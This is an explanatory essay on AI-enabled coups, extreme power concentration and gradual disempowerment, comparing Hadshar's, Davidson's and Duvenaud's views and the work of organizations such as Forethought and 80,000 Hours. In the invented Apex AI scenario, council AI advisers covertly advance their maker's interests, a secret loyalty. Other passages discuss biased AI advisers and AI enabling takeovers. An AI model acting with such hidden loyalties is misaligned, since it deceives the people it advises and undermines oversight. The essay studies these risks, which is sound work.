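Faster AI progress weakens the case for waiting, because Davidson's argument depends on a long gap between the first clear signs of trouble and the point of no return. A country that takes five years to recognize a problem and pass a working law can respond in time to a 20-year decline, but not to a four-year one. Rapid progress would also bring better AI advisers sooner, which supports his argument. But companies can adopt a new model in weeks, while treaties and constitutional changes would still take years unless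 governments learned to act much faster.

Both camps have returned to these questions since Davidson's post. The Duvenaud interview came out in January 2026 but was recorded on August 21, 2025, according to Rob Wiblin's summary, so it shows what Duvenaud thought that summer. Rose Hadshar, who wrote the coup report with Davidson and Finnveden, has since given gradual change more weight than Davidson did in his notes. According to Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of a podcast interview, Hadshar argues that gradual changes, such as growing inequality and a declining ability to understand the world, could be as dangerous as deliberate power grabs.

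## Rose Hadshar's account of extreme power concentration

80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that address major world problems, first covered this danger in April 2025, the month the coup report came out. Its article, *AI-enabled power grabs*, drew largely on that report. In December, 80,000 Hours replaced it with a much broader article, *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025), which covers coups together with slower processes that could leave a few people in charge.

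Hadshar explained the change to Zershaaneh Qureshi in an interview for 80,000 Hours. She had first drafted an article on AI-enabled coups, but worried that the word "coups" would start political fights and make it harder to build a broad coalition. She had also begun to care more about other ways power could become concentrated. In her announcement of the article, *New 80k problem profile*, she thanked Davidson, as well as Nora Ammann and David Duvenaud from the disempowerment paper, for a mixture of comments, disagreement and support.

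Hadshar's article for 80,000 Hours concerns much greater inequality of power than exists today. No country now earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and the highest revenue of any company, Walmart's, equals about 0.6 percent of world output. She describes three routes to a world in which a few people make all the important decisions: power grabs, economic forces and epistemic interference.

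### The three routes

In a power grab, people use AI to seize control of existing institutions. Hadshar mostly follows the coup report here, but she points out that a successful coup wouldn't by itself amount to extreme power concentration, because no government today makes all the important decisions. A group that took over one country could still be far from controlling the future. A coup might also come last, after other processes had concentrated most of the power.

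Economic forces could make a few people so rich that existing institutions no longer constrain them. One possibility is Drago and Laine's intelligence curse. They credit Norway's institutions with saving it from the similar curse associated with oil, but Hadshar suggested to Qureshi that Norway may also have escaped because it depended less on oil. She put oil's share of state revenue at about 30 percent in Norway, 70 percent in the Gulf states and 90 percent in Equatorial Guinea. She expects nearly all revenue to come from AI eventually, so if the share is what matters, good institutions may not save today's democracies. These figures can't show which factor protected Norway, since it had both better institutions and less dependence on oil.

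A commenter on Hadshar's earlier notes, *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, was more hopeful. The commenter expected that even if oil made up 95 percent of its economy, Norway would remain a democracy and share enough of the money that its poorest tenth would live better than the richest tenth in any major Western country today. But Norway was the only country the commenter knew of that was already a rich democracy when it became rich in natural resources.

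A company or country might also outgrow the rest of the world. About half of the world's income, roughly $50 trillion a year, pays for human labor, so whoever monopolized AI that replaced labor could earn trillions. A country that started with half of world output and grew 30 percent a year, while everyone else grew 3 percent, would produce 99 percent of the total after about 20 years. Hadshar thinks this would take a very determined effort. The country would have to start with more than half of world output, give up some of the gains from trade, and keep its technology from spreading. Its leaders would also set an example that a faction at home could copy. A leader in AI might instead be the first to claim the resources of space, but Hadshar is unsure whether this would give a lasting advantage, since latecomers might build faster probes.

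Epistemic interference is the erosion of people's ability to understand what is happening and act together in their own interests. Some of it could be deliberate. For example, a company might train its AI advisers to favor the company, or lobby each member of Congress with personalized arguments, money and AI help for the next campaign. It could also happen without anyone intending it, since technology may change too fast for people to follow, and secrecy that protects sensitive information also hides who has the best AI.

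Qureshi doubted that this would be much worse than earlier problems with misinformation, since users already expect ChatGPT to be biased about its maker, OpenAI. Hadshar answered that people have learned to believe a good deal of what they read on the internet. She also had journalists and courts in mind more than the general public, since they may have no way to keep up with events except through AI. They could refuse to use AI if its advice were obviously terrible, but would find it harder to give up if the advice were only mildly biased.

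She considers this the least studied route. She grants that better fact-checking and forecasting tools might leave people better informed than they are now, but she expects the powerful to benefit most. Researchers hired today work at human speed, whereas a rich government or company could put millions of AI copies on the same question.

Each route makes the others easier. People who seize a government can enrich themselves and control what the public hears, and rich people can buy the political influence needed to seize one. If citizens can't tell what is going on, they can't organize to stop either the seizure of power or the buying of influence. Even a military coup depends partly on what people believe. Hadshar told Qureshi that plotters who controlled the news might need automated forces in only a small part of the army. She thinks epistemic interference probably couldn't produce extreme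 power concentration on its own, but it could keep people from noticing the other routes in time.

### Apex AI

Hadshar's article illustrates these routes with an invented company, Apex AI. In 2029 Apex builds a system that can do AI research as well as human scientists, and the system's capabilities improve very quickly. Competitors, including some in China, are only months behind. The US government fears China will overtake it, so it brings all American AI development into a classified program, Project Fortress, under a council of officials and company executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

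By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue, unemployment is rising, and the council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers. Apex wants to merge with another company, Paradox AI, which would give them a combined 60 percent of the computing power behind American AI. The president proposes blocking the merger, but the council's economic models predict that this would cause economic collapse and let China pull ahead, and the proposal is quietly dropped. Citizens ask their own AI advisers about the merger, but most of these are weaker versions of Apex or Paradox models and argue that it is in the national interest.

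In Hadshar's scenario, the American economy has tripled by 2035 while other countries have stagnated. The executives' AI systems draft most of the council's proposals, evaluate the options and choose what information the other members see. The executives could take over the council outright and dictate terms to other countries, but they already get the decisions they want.

Nobody stages an open coup, but the outcome isn't an accident. The council's AI systems covertly advance Apex's interests, and less advanced models can't detect it. This closely resembles a secret loyalty, except that Apex uses it to win committee arguments rather than to command an army. Hadshar doesn't say whether anyone at Apex trained the systems to do this. She notes elsewhere in the article that AI advisers could favor their makers because they were deliberately trained to, or because nobody thought carefully about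 how training might bias them.

The other steps look like ordinary politics. Officials centralize AI because they fear a rival, and a president backs down when warned of economic collapse. The scenario would probably go differently if the council bought its advisers from several independent companies, or if outside auditors had models as good as Apex's. This is why Hadshar recommends sharing the best AI with bodies such as Congress and auditors.

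Qureshi found it hard to believe that people in a democracy would let anyone take away political rights that earlier generations had fought for. Hadshar said she didn't expect the United States to abolish the vote. In her scenario, political parties choose their candidates with the help of biased AI from large technology companies, so every candidate is acceptable to those companies. Voters have no jobs and elect whoever promises the most generous handouts. The voters become richer, while a small group decides foreign policy and investment and influences what people believe, including about whether AI systems deserve rights.

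### Three cases

In a note to her 80,000 Hours article, Hadshar writes that extreme power concentration and gradual disempowerment overlap heavily but aren't the same. Extreme power concentration requires that some humans hold power, however few, and it includes sudden seizures of power by people who want it. Gradual disempowerment includes outcomes in which AI systems hold the power and, at the extreme, no human has any. The same competitive pressures could produce either result, depending on whether they leave a few people in control.

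Suppose a general uses robot soldiers to overthrow the government of a medium-sized country. This is an AI-enabled coup, not gradual disempowerment. Hadshar would study it as a possible step toward extreme power concentration, but not as an instance of it, because other governments and companies still make most of the world's important decisions. A coup in the country that leads in AI would bring its new rulers much closer to that level of power.

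"Extreme power concentration" and "gradual disempowerment" would both describe a world in which AI has replaced nearly all workers and a few dozen owners of the leading AI companies have ended up deciding what governments do, although none of them set out to take over. Most people would have lost their influence in the way that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and those who still had it would be few enough to meet Hadshar's definition. Davidson found this kind of gradual disempowerment the most convincing.

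Gradual disempowerment falls outside Hadshar's subject if it leaves no human in control. For example, AI might run competing companies and ministries, and even the shareholders and ministers might be unable to change what these organizations do. Power might not be concentrated in that case either. In *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, she distinguished concentration from a "power shift", in which many actors still share power but none of them is human.

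Hadshar doesn't consider the distinction between human and AI rule very important. Researchers who work on gradual disempowerment had told her it was arbitrary, and she partly agreed. She said in the 80,000 Hours interview she had drawn it to make the subject smaller and easier to analyze. Many scenarios would involve both kinds of power, and she sees no obvious reason to think rule by a few humans would be much better than rule by AI.

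Hadshar finds it more useful to ask whether someone is deliberately seeking power, which is a separate question from how fast the process is. A group of politicians might follow a ten-year plan to turn a democracy into a dictatorship, which would be gradual but deliberate. Or competing companies might release extremely persuasive AI before anyone has developed defenses against it, and most people could lose their ability to act in their own interests within months, without anyone having planned it.

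A commenter objected that anything that survives, including institutions, has to seek power in some sense, so the contrast doesn't hold. Hadshar clarified that she was asking whether it helps to picture an actor consciously trying to concentrate power, and admitted there was probably a better concept. The difficulty remains in cases like Apex, where executives exploit a situation that many other people helped to create.

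### How she weighs deliberate and gradual routes

Hadshar told Qureshi in December 2025 that she and Davidson disagreed about how central power grabs were. She said Davidson also took economic forces and epistemic interference seriously, but she saw more value than he did in giving them additional attention. She expected power grabs to come late, perhaps after a long and messy process had transformed the world. By then, plans to protect today's US government might be irrelevant, because the group seizing power could be a new kind of organization made up of humans and AI.

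Hadshar was still very uncertain. Some people had told her that power grabs were too far-fetched to worry about, and others that they were the most important part of the problem. She thought both were too confident. If she had to choose one area to work on, she would choose epistemic interference, mainly because better public understanding would help against every route to extreme power concentration. She could make that choice even if she thought coups were more likely, because it is about where work would be most useful.

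Qureshi then suggested that deliberate attempts were more worrying than structural change, because an adversary would try to defeat any defense. Hadshar found the distinction confusing but said that, if she had to pick, she would agree. She added that the world would probably contain powerful people acting strategically to gain more power. Qureshi's summary gives equal weight to gradual and deliberate routes and omits this part of her answer.

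Her ranking is therefore closer to Davidson's than it first appears. He worried more about coups in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, but his tenfold figure doesn't compare the odds of a coup with those of a slow takeover by AI owners, because both count as extreme power concentration. Hadshar gives no odds for either.

Hadshar and Davidson differ more over whether it matters that a few humans stay in charge. Davidson's main criticism of the gradual disempowerment paper was that it hadn't shown how those few would lose power too. If Hadshar is right that rule by a few people and rule by AI could be about equally bad for everyone else, his criticism may change how researchers classify the danger without showing that it is much smaller.

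The speed of AI progress also affects which route matters most. A company could secretly build a robot army only if its AI improved extremely fast and got far ahead of everyone else's. A president who makes the army's AI personally loyal wouldn't need such a lead, and could buy the systems from several competing companies. Hadshar expects most of the economic routes to take effect late, perhaps after years of gradual change. Epistemic interference may matter more when progress is slower, because people would have time to turn better information into wealth and influence.

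Different routes to extreme power concentration call for different remedies. Auditing AI models for secret loyalties could prevent a hidden takeover of the military but would do little about gradual disempowerment. Hadshar pointed out that such audits might also help a government seize power. A well-meaning company might secretly build in a way to shut down its systems if officials misused them, and an audit would remove that protection. Transparency about who has which AI capabilities would help in more of these situations. Some tools that help citizens coordinate would also help plotters.

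### Objections to the broad category

Hadshar presents her article as an interim attempt. In *New 80k problem profile*, she said that researchers had no agreed way of thinking about power concentration. Some count AI takeover as a form of it, while others want to treat the concentration of human power separately. Some worry only about one ruler or a handful, while others would include hundreds or thousands of people with unchecked power. Among those who worry about deliberate seizures of power, some have company executives in mind and others heads of state. She wanted more research on how power grabs, gradual disempowerment and the intelligence curse compare in importance and affect one another.

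In earlier notes, Hadshar wrote that some people use "power concentration" for most of the dangers of AI, including AI takeover. She understood the appeal but preferred narrower categories. Her article still covers threats as different as a secret robot army and a biased news summary. She argues that these could contribute to the same outcome, and that someone who studies only one of them may miss how it depends on the others.

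A reader of the announcement thought Hadshar had left out the most important economic argument, which came from the writer Wei Dai. Dai argued that large organizations become inefficient partly because people are hard to coordinate. Copies of one AI system might be much easier to coordinate, so the largest organization could keep growing. Hadshar replied that such an organization might be less creative, and that the same flaw could affect every copy. She also thought this would lead to extreme power concentration only if one actor had much better AI, because otherwise its rivals could use the same method.

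Another reader thought the outcome might not be very bad, because most people's selfish wants are limited. Someone with the resources of a galaxy could satisfy them and have an enormous amount left for others. In an earlier argument about a similar idea, a commenter on Hadshar's notes doubted that good intentions would survive a conflict with material interests, and gave the example of European colonists. Christian Europeans had long been relatively opposed to slavery, at least of other Christians, but found justifications for it once they needed labor in the Americas. The example shows how easily people can justify cruelty that benefits them. It applies less clearly to rulers with unlimited AI labor, who would gain nothing by enslaving anyone, though they might still neglect people who were of no use to them.

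Hadshar considers similar arguments in the article but doesn't find them compelling. Rulers whose power was completely secure would have less reason to censor or torture people, but they could still act out of spite or fanaticism. She also considers whether concentration would reduce other dangers. A sole AI developer would have no competitors and so less reason to neglect safety, and fewer people would have access to AI that could design biological weapons. But rivals might take greater risks while competing to become that sole developer, so she is unsure whether the overall effect would be good or bad.

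*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) objects more generally that concentrated influence alone doesn't establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. A complete argument also has to explain how that influence becomes harmful and why nobody can correct it. Hadshar offers part of that explanation. Strikes and uprisings would lose their force after automation, AI could preserve a ruler's values after death, and a single world power would have no rivals to bring it down. She told Qureshi that she was generally skeptical of claims that anything would last forever, but she thought extreme concentration would be bad enough to be worth preventing even if it lasted only ten years.

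### Later definitions

One of the main differences between Hadshar's account and the definition in Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026) is how long the power has to last. Their definition requires that AI enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, that they use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and that the arrangement become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully challenge or reverse it. A worldwide oligarchy that collapsed after ten years would fit Hadshar's description but probably not theirs. Hadshar gave Stead and Hobbs feedback on earlier drafts.

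Their definition leads to similar conclusions in the three cases. The general's coup would qualify only if it led to lasting disempowerment of most people worldwide. Rule by AI owners would qualify once it was entrenched. A world of competing institutions that no human controls would not qualify, because no small group holds the power. It is less clear whether a single AI system that ruled everyone would qualify, since the definition refers to an "actor" without specifying that the actor has to be human.

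Stead and Hobbs combine the coup and disempowerment arguments in their account of entrenchment. Loyal AI could replace the generals and senior officials whose support a ruler now needs, which is the coup report's main concern. It could also make the rest of the population unnecessary as workers, soldiers and customers, which is closer to Kulveit and colleagues' argument. As evidence that access to AI is already unequal, they report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. This figure supports the first part of their definition, but it doesn't show that the companies have disempowered a majority or entrenched their position.

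Other definitions are looser. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, a 2026 funding call, describes the danger as a small group gaining durable control over everyone else's lives. This covers both coups and slower routes, and as in Hadshar's definition, people end up in control. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, uses a much broader category that combines centralized power with an unfair distribution of AI's benefits. That category would cover a world where rich countries gained far more from AI than poor ones, even if power remained widely spread, so expert concern about it is not evidence that experts expect a few people to rule the world.

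*PowerBench* (2026) tests how much language models help users who want to shift power. It also checks whether the help depends on the language of the request, whom the request would affect, and who is asking, such as a person or an AI agent. It cites the three-part definition from Stead and Hobbs but doesn't measure whether power has become concentrated. The test is most relevant to deliberate attempts to gain power. A firm that replaces its staff to save money may never make a request the test covers, even if thousands of such decisions together leave most people with no influence.

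## What the disempowerment authors say about coups

In December 2025 Hadshar discussed coups, power concentration and checks and balances with Nora Ammann, one of the disempowerment paper's six authors. Forethought published the conversation, which Hadshar's article on extreme power concentration had partly prompted. David Duvenaud, another of the six, expects gradual disempowerment to come first and probably to end in a coup or some other sudden loss of power, but he doesn't think avoiding a coup would make people safe.

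### Ammann and Hadshar on checks and balances

In a 2026 episode of Forethought's *ForeCast*, Ammann and Hadshar discussed whether the danger is better described in terms of "power concentration" or checks and balances, according to the episode notes. Hadshar reported that Ammann saw the undermining of existing checks and balances as the most important general cause of the risk.

Hadshar then worked out what this might mean, though she said Ammann would probably put it differently. She distinguished three kinds of check. Someone could remove any of them on purpose, or they could fail without anyone intending it.

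| Kind of check | Examples today | How someone could remove it | How it could fail unplanned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | Laws, elections | A sudden power grab, or slow backsliding | Events move faster than election cycles, or companies become far more capable than governments |
| Hard power | Many people have money, weapons or the ability to earn | One group quickly develops much better military technology | AI replaces human labor |
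| Soft | Access to information, and the advantage that truth often has over lies | Powerful people interfere with what others can learn | Companies compete to release very persuasive AI before defenses exist |

A coup is only one way to lose one kind of check, and it becomes easier as the other checks weaken. Hadshar said she would worry much more about courts and elections if a few people already controlled most of the weapons and information. But she didn't think the checks had to fail in any particular order. A group with a sudden lead in military technology might be able to stage a coup before most people had lost their jobs.

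Hadshar felt a little disoriented when she read the disempowerment paper, with its abstract division into the economy, culture and states. Thinking about checks helped her see why the paper uses those three.

In an interview for 80,000 Hours, Qureshi asked Hadshar whether existing checks and balances would prevent extreme power concentration. Hadshar answered that they had developed over centuries to restrain people working at human speed, and might not restrain someone with a vast AI workforce. Suppose a court needs six months to hear a case. It can stop a ministry that takes two years to build an illegal surveillance system, but if AI builds the system in a week, the ministry will have been using it for months before the court rules.

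Asking whether power is checked leads to different conclusions from counting how many people hold it. Ammann and Hadshar discussed when centralizing power can be good. A strong agency that courts and voters can still overrule is much less worrying than one they can't. But checks don't have to involve people. If AI-run companies and ministries restrained one another, a coup would be hard to stage, yet humans would have lost all their influence. Checks and balances therefore protect against gradual disempowerment only if people still hold some of them.

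Ammann and Hadshar also discussed possible responses, including transparency, protection for whistleblowers, and whether developers can train AI to follow the law, as the coup report recommends. They talked about how AI agents might prove they are trustworthy and form coalitions strong enough to withstand those that aren't.

Ammann discussed similar problems in the Future of Life Institute interview *How to Avoid Two AI Catastrophes*, about domination and chaos. The interview covers rogue AI, runaway competition, and possible defenses such as secure software and AI that helps rivals bargain. Guarding against both catastrophes is hard because an authority strong enough to end runaway competition might also be strong enough to dominate everyone, which is why bargaining between rivals is attractive.

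### Duvenaud's sequence

Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that gradual disempowerment is already happening in a few small ways. He thinks it will probably continue until AI runs much of the military or people have far less connection to the state. Then he expects a faster loss of power, which could be an ordinary coup or an unforeseen takeover by some strange new cartel-like government. He also said that an alignment failure could cut the gradual process short.

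In this account, a coup is a likely later stage of gradual disempowerment, and the earlier stages help cause it. People who no longer understand what the government is doing, and have no role in it, would struggle to stop someone from taking it over. Duvenaud added that the paper's own argument doesn't depend on any sudden event.

This makes it hard to compare the two risks by asking which is more likely. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a coup, and that more than half the time the plotters could succeed only because of years of drift. Someone who classifies outcomes by the final event would count the whole 10 percent as coup risk. But stopping the drift would prevent most of those coups, so a high estimate of coup risk can be a reason to work on gradual disempowerment.

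### Robot armies and the soldier on the phone

Duvenaud adds to Davidson's explanation of why automation makes coups easier. Davidson stresses that plotters have to convince soldiers they have already won. Duvenaud points out that soldiers also tell everyone else what is going on. If a man announces on the radio that he is the new president, people can phone soldiers they know and learn that the old government is still in control. With a robot army, only a few people with administrator access might know who commands it, and outsiders couldn't find out until somebody used force.

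Whoever had that access also wouldn't have to persuade anyone that they were the legitimate ruler, and they would need fewer accomplices, any of whom might expose the plot. If a plot needs 500 people, and each independently has a 2 percent chance of exposing it, the chance that they all keep quiet is about 1 in 24,000. If it needs only five administrators, the chance is about 90 percent. Real soldiers influence one another, so their choices aren't independent and the larger plot would have a better chance than 1 in 24,000, but the difference would remain large.

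Automation could also prevent some coups. The ten men who took power in Ghana relied on the rest of the army staying out of it. A small group couldn't use a radio announcement to bluff robots that obey only authorized commands. The danger would come from people who control those commands or could steal that control.

### Governments that don't need a coup

Duvenaud also sees losing the ability to stage a coup as part of the problem. He listed that ability, along with strikes, among the things that make governments care what people think. Kulveit and colleagues made a similar point when they discussed what restrains autocrats.

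Duvenaud thinks AI could widen the gap between governments and citizens here. When Wiblin asked why people's own AI advisers wouldn't protect them, Duvenaud doubted that a government would let AI help citizens organize a really effective protest, or a coup against rulers they had good reason to dislike, though he agreed that it shouldn't help anyone build bombs. He expected the government to have AI that did whatever it asked, while everyone else had limited civilian versions. The coup report says a general's AI should refuse illegal requests just as a citizen's should, but Duvenaud fears that in practice only the citizen's AI will refuse.

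Wiblin then asked how a leader who wanted to stay in power indefinitely might gradually weaken democracy. Duvenaud said he expected competitive pressure to force any party that won power to disempower the population. He didn't exactly fear one party taking over and staying in power.

Duvenaud starts with people who have no work and live on a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. They can't earn more, so the main way to get ahead is to persuade the government to give their group a bigger share. Politics then matters much more to everyone. Democracies can tolerate protests that block roads partly because most people have jobs and can't protest every day. If 30 or 40 percent of the population were free to protest every day, he thought the state would collapse unless it made protest less effective.

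Wiblin saw a tension in this because people seemed to be losing political power while becoming better able to cause trouble. Duvenaud replied that this ability would be the immediate reason for the crackdown. Wiblin still doubted that competition between countries would be fierce enough to make leaders take away political freedom, especially while citizens had substantial wealth and wanted to defend their rights. Duvenaud conceded that leaders might see the danger and coordinate early enough to avoid it.

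Wiblin's doubt seems reasonable. A rich government could respond to unrest with larger payments, which might cost less than repression. But payments wouldn't necessarily preserve anyone's influence. Duvenaud's closest present-day comparison was Saudi Arabia, where oil money supports many relatives of the princes in comfortable jobs with little real work. These relatives have very little freedom to take part in politics, and anyone who makes trouble for Mohammed bin Salman is likely to lose at least the job.

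Even if Duvenaud is right, this story need not involve a coup. One government might restrict marches and lose the next election, and its successor might keep the restriction and add another. Unlike in an executive coup, there might be no leader who stays in office long enough to benefit, so rules to stop leaders from overstaying would do little.

Duvenaud also described a much slower process that doesn't require a crackdown. At first, almost every service becomes better and cheaper, and people may live comfortably for a long time while the machine economy grows. Eventually, something basic such as land or energy becomes scarce again. A family living on an acre then looks "criminally decadent", because the same resources could run millions of virtual beings that seem more deserving. He compared this to property taxes, which already push some older people out of houses that are larger than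 they need.

Wiblin objected that humans would surely have secured a permanent share of the Earth by then, since it is tiny compared with the resources in space. Duvenaud asked who could promise that on everyone's behalf. He said that monkeys living beside a growing city might be safe if one government decided to protect their forest, but without one, somebody will always own the land next door and have a reason to expand into the forest.

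To Duvenaud, this suggests that the only stable good outcomes involve strong global coordination, which also scares him because the world could get stuck with a bad version of it. An institution that could protect people's land forever would be a tempting target for a coup, so preventing coups would still matter a great deal in his preferred future, though it wouldn't be enough.

### Who writes the instructions

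Duvenaud began working on these questions partly by asking people at AI companies what would happen after they built an aligned AI, and how it would come to be running a country. He thought the government would ask for a version that never refused an order, and would find a way to make the company supply it. This is close to singular loyalty, though he described AI loyal to the government in general rather than to one leader. But a government that already had such AI could make it obey one leader without replacing many people.

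He therefore expects major political fights over AI constitutions, which are the written principles that developers train a model to follow, and over system prompts, which are the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything. A politician who wants to please a group of voters now has to pass a complicated subsidy. In the future, Duvenaud said, they could promise to add an instruction for the AI to put that group first.

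Duvenaud wants people to take changes to these documents as seriously as changes to a national constitution. Wiblin pointed out that countries protect their constitutions by making them hard to change, whereas companies revise AI instructions all the time. Duvenaud thought governments would legislate the wording anyway, and would do it badly before anyone had deliberated properly.

Ordinary politics could make a coup easier. If legislators get used to adding lines to the government's AI instructions, they may see a line that gives the president's orders priority as just another political favor. Nobody would need to hide the line, and a president might not use it for years.

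Duvenaud distrusts government, so he is more favorable to open-source AI, which people can run and adjust themselves. He thinks it might be the only kind that truly serves its users. He is very worried about biological weapons, but expects them to become an excuse for more government control than the danger justifies. When Wiblin asked why he was so pessimistic, he agreed that excessive government control was probably a large part of the reason.

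He would be much more optimistic if everyone could have open-source AI that served its users but couldn't help with terrorism or very destructive power grabs. That would depend on tamper-resistant models, which Drago hopes researchers can build.

David Krueger, another of the disempowerment authors, founded an organization called Evitable. The journalist who interviewed him for Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* wrote that if Krueger and others want to give the state enormous new powers for the sake of AI safety, they must first convince enough people that an AI apocalypse is plausible. The journalist's concern is about governments gaining power openly through safety policy. That would not be a coup, but a later plotter could inherit the powers.

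### Whether a human ruler would be better, and for how long

Duvenaud cares more about a state's incentives than about who runs it, so he wouldn't be very scared of a government of machines if humans were still indispensable in some important roles. He said that even the North Korean government has to feed its farmers and soldiers. On this view, a coup that put a human in charge of an automated state wouldn't protect anyone from gradual disempowerment.

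But Duvenaud sounded less worried when Wiblin described the United States or China pulling ahead in AI and seizing power over the world. He said this would in a sense still be a winning scenario, because at least some humans' values would shape the future. He also called himself morally confused.

These remarks are easier to reconcile if they are about different timescales. For citizens alive at the time, a human dictator who doesn't need them could be as dangerous as a machine. Over thousands of years, a human ruler might still preserve more of what people care about than unrestrained competition would. Hadshar, who saw no obvious reason to prefer rule by a few humans, might accept the first point and question the second.

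Duvenaud also doubts that one ruler could stay in control forever. He put the chance of a stable world power that mostly gets its values wrong at 5 or 10 percent, because he expects competition to prevail eventually. Empires have always failed when they tried to fix their values in place, and even the human body, which polices its own cells, gets cancer. Wiblin had the opposite intuition, that either one group would take over completely or powerful groups would negotiate a division of resources because they would see that the alternative was destruction. Duvenaud said his intuitions were weak and that nobody should take his answer very seriously.

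Duvenaud's figure reflects a disagreement with Davidson and colleagues, who think AI could enforce a ruler's wishes indefinitely. If they are right, a successful coup in the leading country could determine the future. Duvenaud's view implies that competition would eventually weaken the new regime, and that whatever replaced it might serve people no better. His figure isn't an estimate of coup risk, though, because a coup might capture only one country or collapse after a decade, and a world power could arise through a treaty.

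The history of empires is weak evidence here, because emperors depended on governors and soldiers who could turn against them, while an AI workforce might not turn against its ruler. Cancer is a better comparison. It starts when copies of the body's own cells stop cooperating, and copies of a loyal AI might also change over time. But a ruler could compare each copy with the original far more easily than a body can inspect its cells.

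### What would test the sequence

Raymond Douglas discussed the paper with Forethought in September 2025, and Forethought released an interview with Duvenaud about two weeks later. If the argument Douglas and his five co-authors made is right, preventing coups wouldn't be enough, however likely coups are. Kulveit addressed coups more directly in his replies to Davidson, where he predicted that Americans would resist a personal dictatorship.

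Duvenaud and his co-authors have also worked with Gideon Futerman, a researcher in the MATS program, on a more detailed account of how people might lose control without a takeover. It covers cases where humans could still shut down or modify the AI but build institutions that don't serve them.

The Gradual Disempowerment Index, which Turan and Kulveit are helping to develop, is meant to turn the argument into concrete questions that experts and skilled forecasters can bet on. It could also test Duvenaud's view that people's influence would decline for years before anyone attempted a coup. If plotters instead seized a country where citizens still had jobs and effective votes and the soldiers were still human, work on gradual disempowerment would have largely missed the danger.

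## Organizations that gave both concerns a platform

Several organizations gave airtime to both AI-enabled coups and gradual disempowerment, but most of the research and money went to coups and power concentration. Organizations can support an idea by researching it, funding research on it, teaching it to newcomers, or interviewing its proponents. An interview commits an organization to little, since hosts often invite guests they disagree with, while paying people to work on a problem for years means prioritizing it over others.

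### Forethought

Forethought published the coup report and later featured the disempowerment authors at length. Max Dalton, Will MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar founded the organization. They began work in mid-2024 and announced Forethought on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2025, a month before the report came out.

When a reader of the announcement asked whether plans for avoiding gradual disempowerment would be in scope, a staff member answered that they definitely would. Forethought's researchers had discussed the disempowerment paper a lot, and Raymond Douglas, one of its authors, had spoken at a seminar. But the team's opinions varied on how valuable the work was. The staff member believed that Davidson and Fin Moorhouse, another researcher, were pretty worried about this kind of scenario.

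That is a little surprising, since Davidson later argued that gradual disempowerment wasn't an important risk of its own. He may have changed his mind, or his colleague may have meant the version Davidson always found convincing, in which a few owners of AI keep their power and everyone else loses it.

The staff member was less convinced than Davidson and Moorhouse, arguing that people would probably foresee the bad scenarios and act to stop them, especially with help from advanced AI. The staff member also thought that the more likely scenarios might be alien without being particularly bad, and that if the outcome was going to be bad, it seemed especially hard to prevent.

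A commenter replied that many people were already failing to see the problem coming, including people in AI safety, who had been too optimistic that companies would put safety ahead of competition. The commenter added that foresight wouldn't be enough, because these are social dilemmas, where everyone acts sensibly and everyone ends up worse off. For example, drivers can all see a traffic jam and still be unable to clear it. The commenter partly agreed that progress was hard, but saw that as a reason to work on the problem more.

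The staff member's reasons are consistent if gradual disempowerment is either easy enough for others to solve or too hard for anyone to solve. They are weaker for cases in between, where people would act if they had good measurements and a workable plan, but nobody has prepared either. The Gradual Disempowerment Index is meant to help in such cases.

The staff member also concluded that the more seriously someone takes gradual disempowerment, the more valuable it would be for AGI to be developed by a single project, perhaps run by several countries, rather than by many competing companies and governments. The staff member was very unsure about this, and it conflicts with the coup report, because a single project with the best AI is also what a plotter would most like to capture.

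In January 2026, Forethought published a series by MacAskill, Hadshar and others on what an international AGI project should look like. According to the episode notes for Forethought's podcast, *ForeCast*, Hadshar discussed voting structures that might make a US-led coalition workable, and the chance that whoever develops AGI first becomes a de facto world government.

Forethought prioritizes coups over gradual disempowerment more clearly in its spending plans than on its podcast. Its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) lists follow-up work on coups under both research and practical impact, including more detailed scenarios, recommendations for companies and governments, and technical research on detecting secret loyalties. It also lists the character of AI systems, making deals with misaligned AI, and the governance of space. It doesn't list gradual disempowerment, though some of the work on AI character,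 such as how a model should respond to someone seeking power, could be relevant to it.

Stefan Torges, a Forethought employee, works on getting others to act on the research. According to Forethought's *Donate* page, he currently focuses on coups, including policy proposals and technical plans for auditing models. Forethought has no comparable position for gradual disempowerment.

Forethought's *Expression of interest (power concentration)* also invited outsiders who wanted to reduce the risk of coups or extreme power concentration to apply for support by February 1, 2026. Forethought might give them seed funding, introduce them to funders and experts, or help them set up a project. Someone working on gradual disempowerment would have fit the call better if their scenario left a few people in charge rather than nobody.

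Forethought's podcast, ForeCast, divided its time more evenly between the two concerns. After the interviews with Douglas and Duvenaud, it released *Checks, Balances, and Power Concentration (with Rose Hadshar and Nora Ammann)* on December 12, 2025. In February 2026, economist Sam Hammond discussed whether liberal democracy could survive AGI. He also discussed why perfect enforcement of existing laws would amount to totalitarianism, a point close to the concern about selective enforcement in the coup report. In March, Phil Trammell discussed runaway inequality and whether autocracies could outgrow democracies after AGI.

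By August 2026, Forethought's *Careers* page listed coups among the organization's main subjects so far. It also listed the conditions for handing decisions to AI as a topic of interest, a main point of disagreement between Davidson and Duvenaud. Forethought may therefore do more work relevant to gradual disempowerment than its use of the term suggests. Forethought tells applicants that it has no house views and is happy for staff to publish things their colleagues strongly disagree with.

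### 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours has produced articles and interviews, and its influence comes from advising people on which problems to work on. It isn't mainly a research organization or a funder. It gives extreme power concentration its highest priority rating, and Forethought reports that 80,000 Hours ranks this problem second, behind power-seeking AI.

This ranking isn't fully independent of Forethought. 80,000 Hours told Forethought that its research was one of the main influences on the new list, and Hadshar was working at Forethought when she wrote the article on power concentration. The two organizations may both be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached their views separately.

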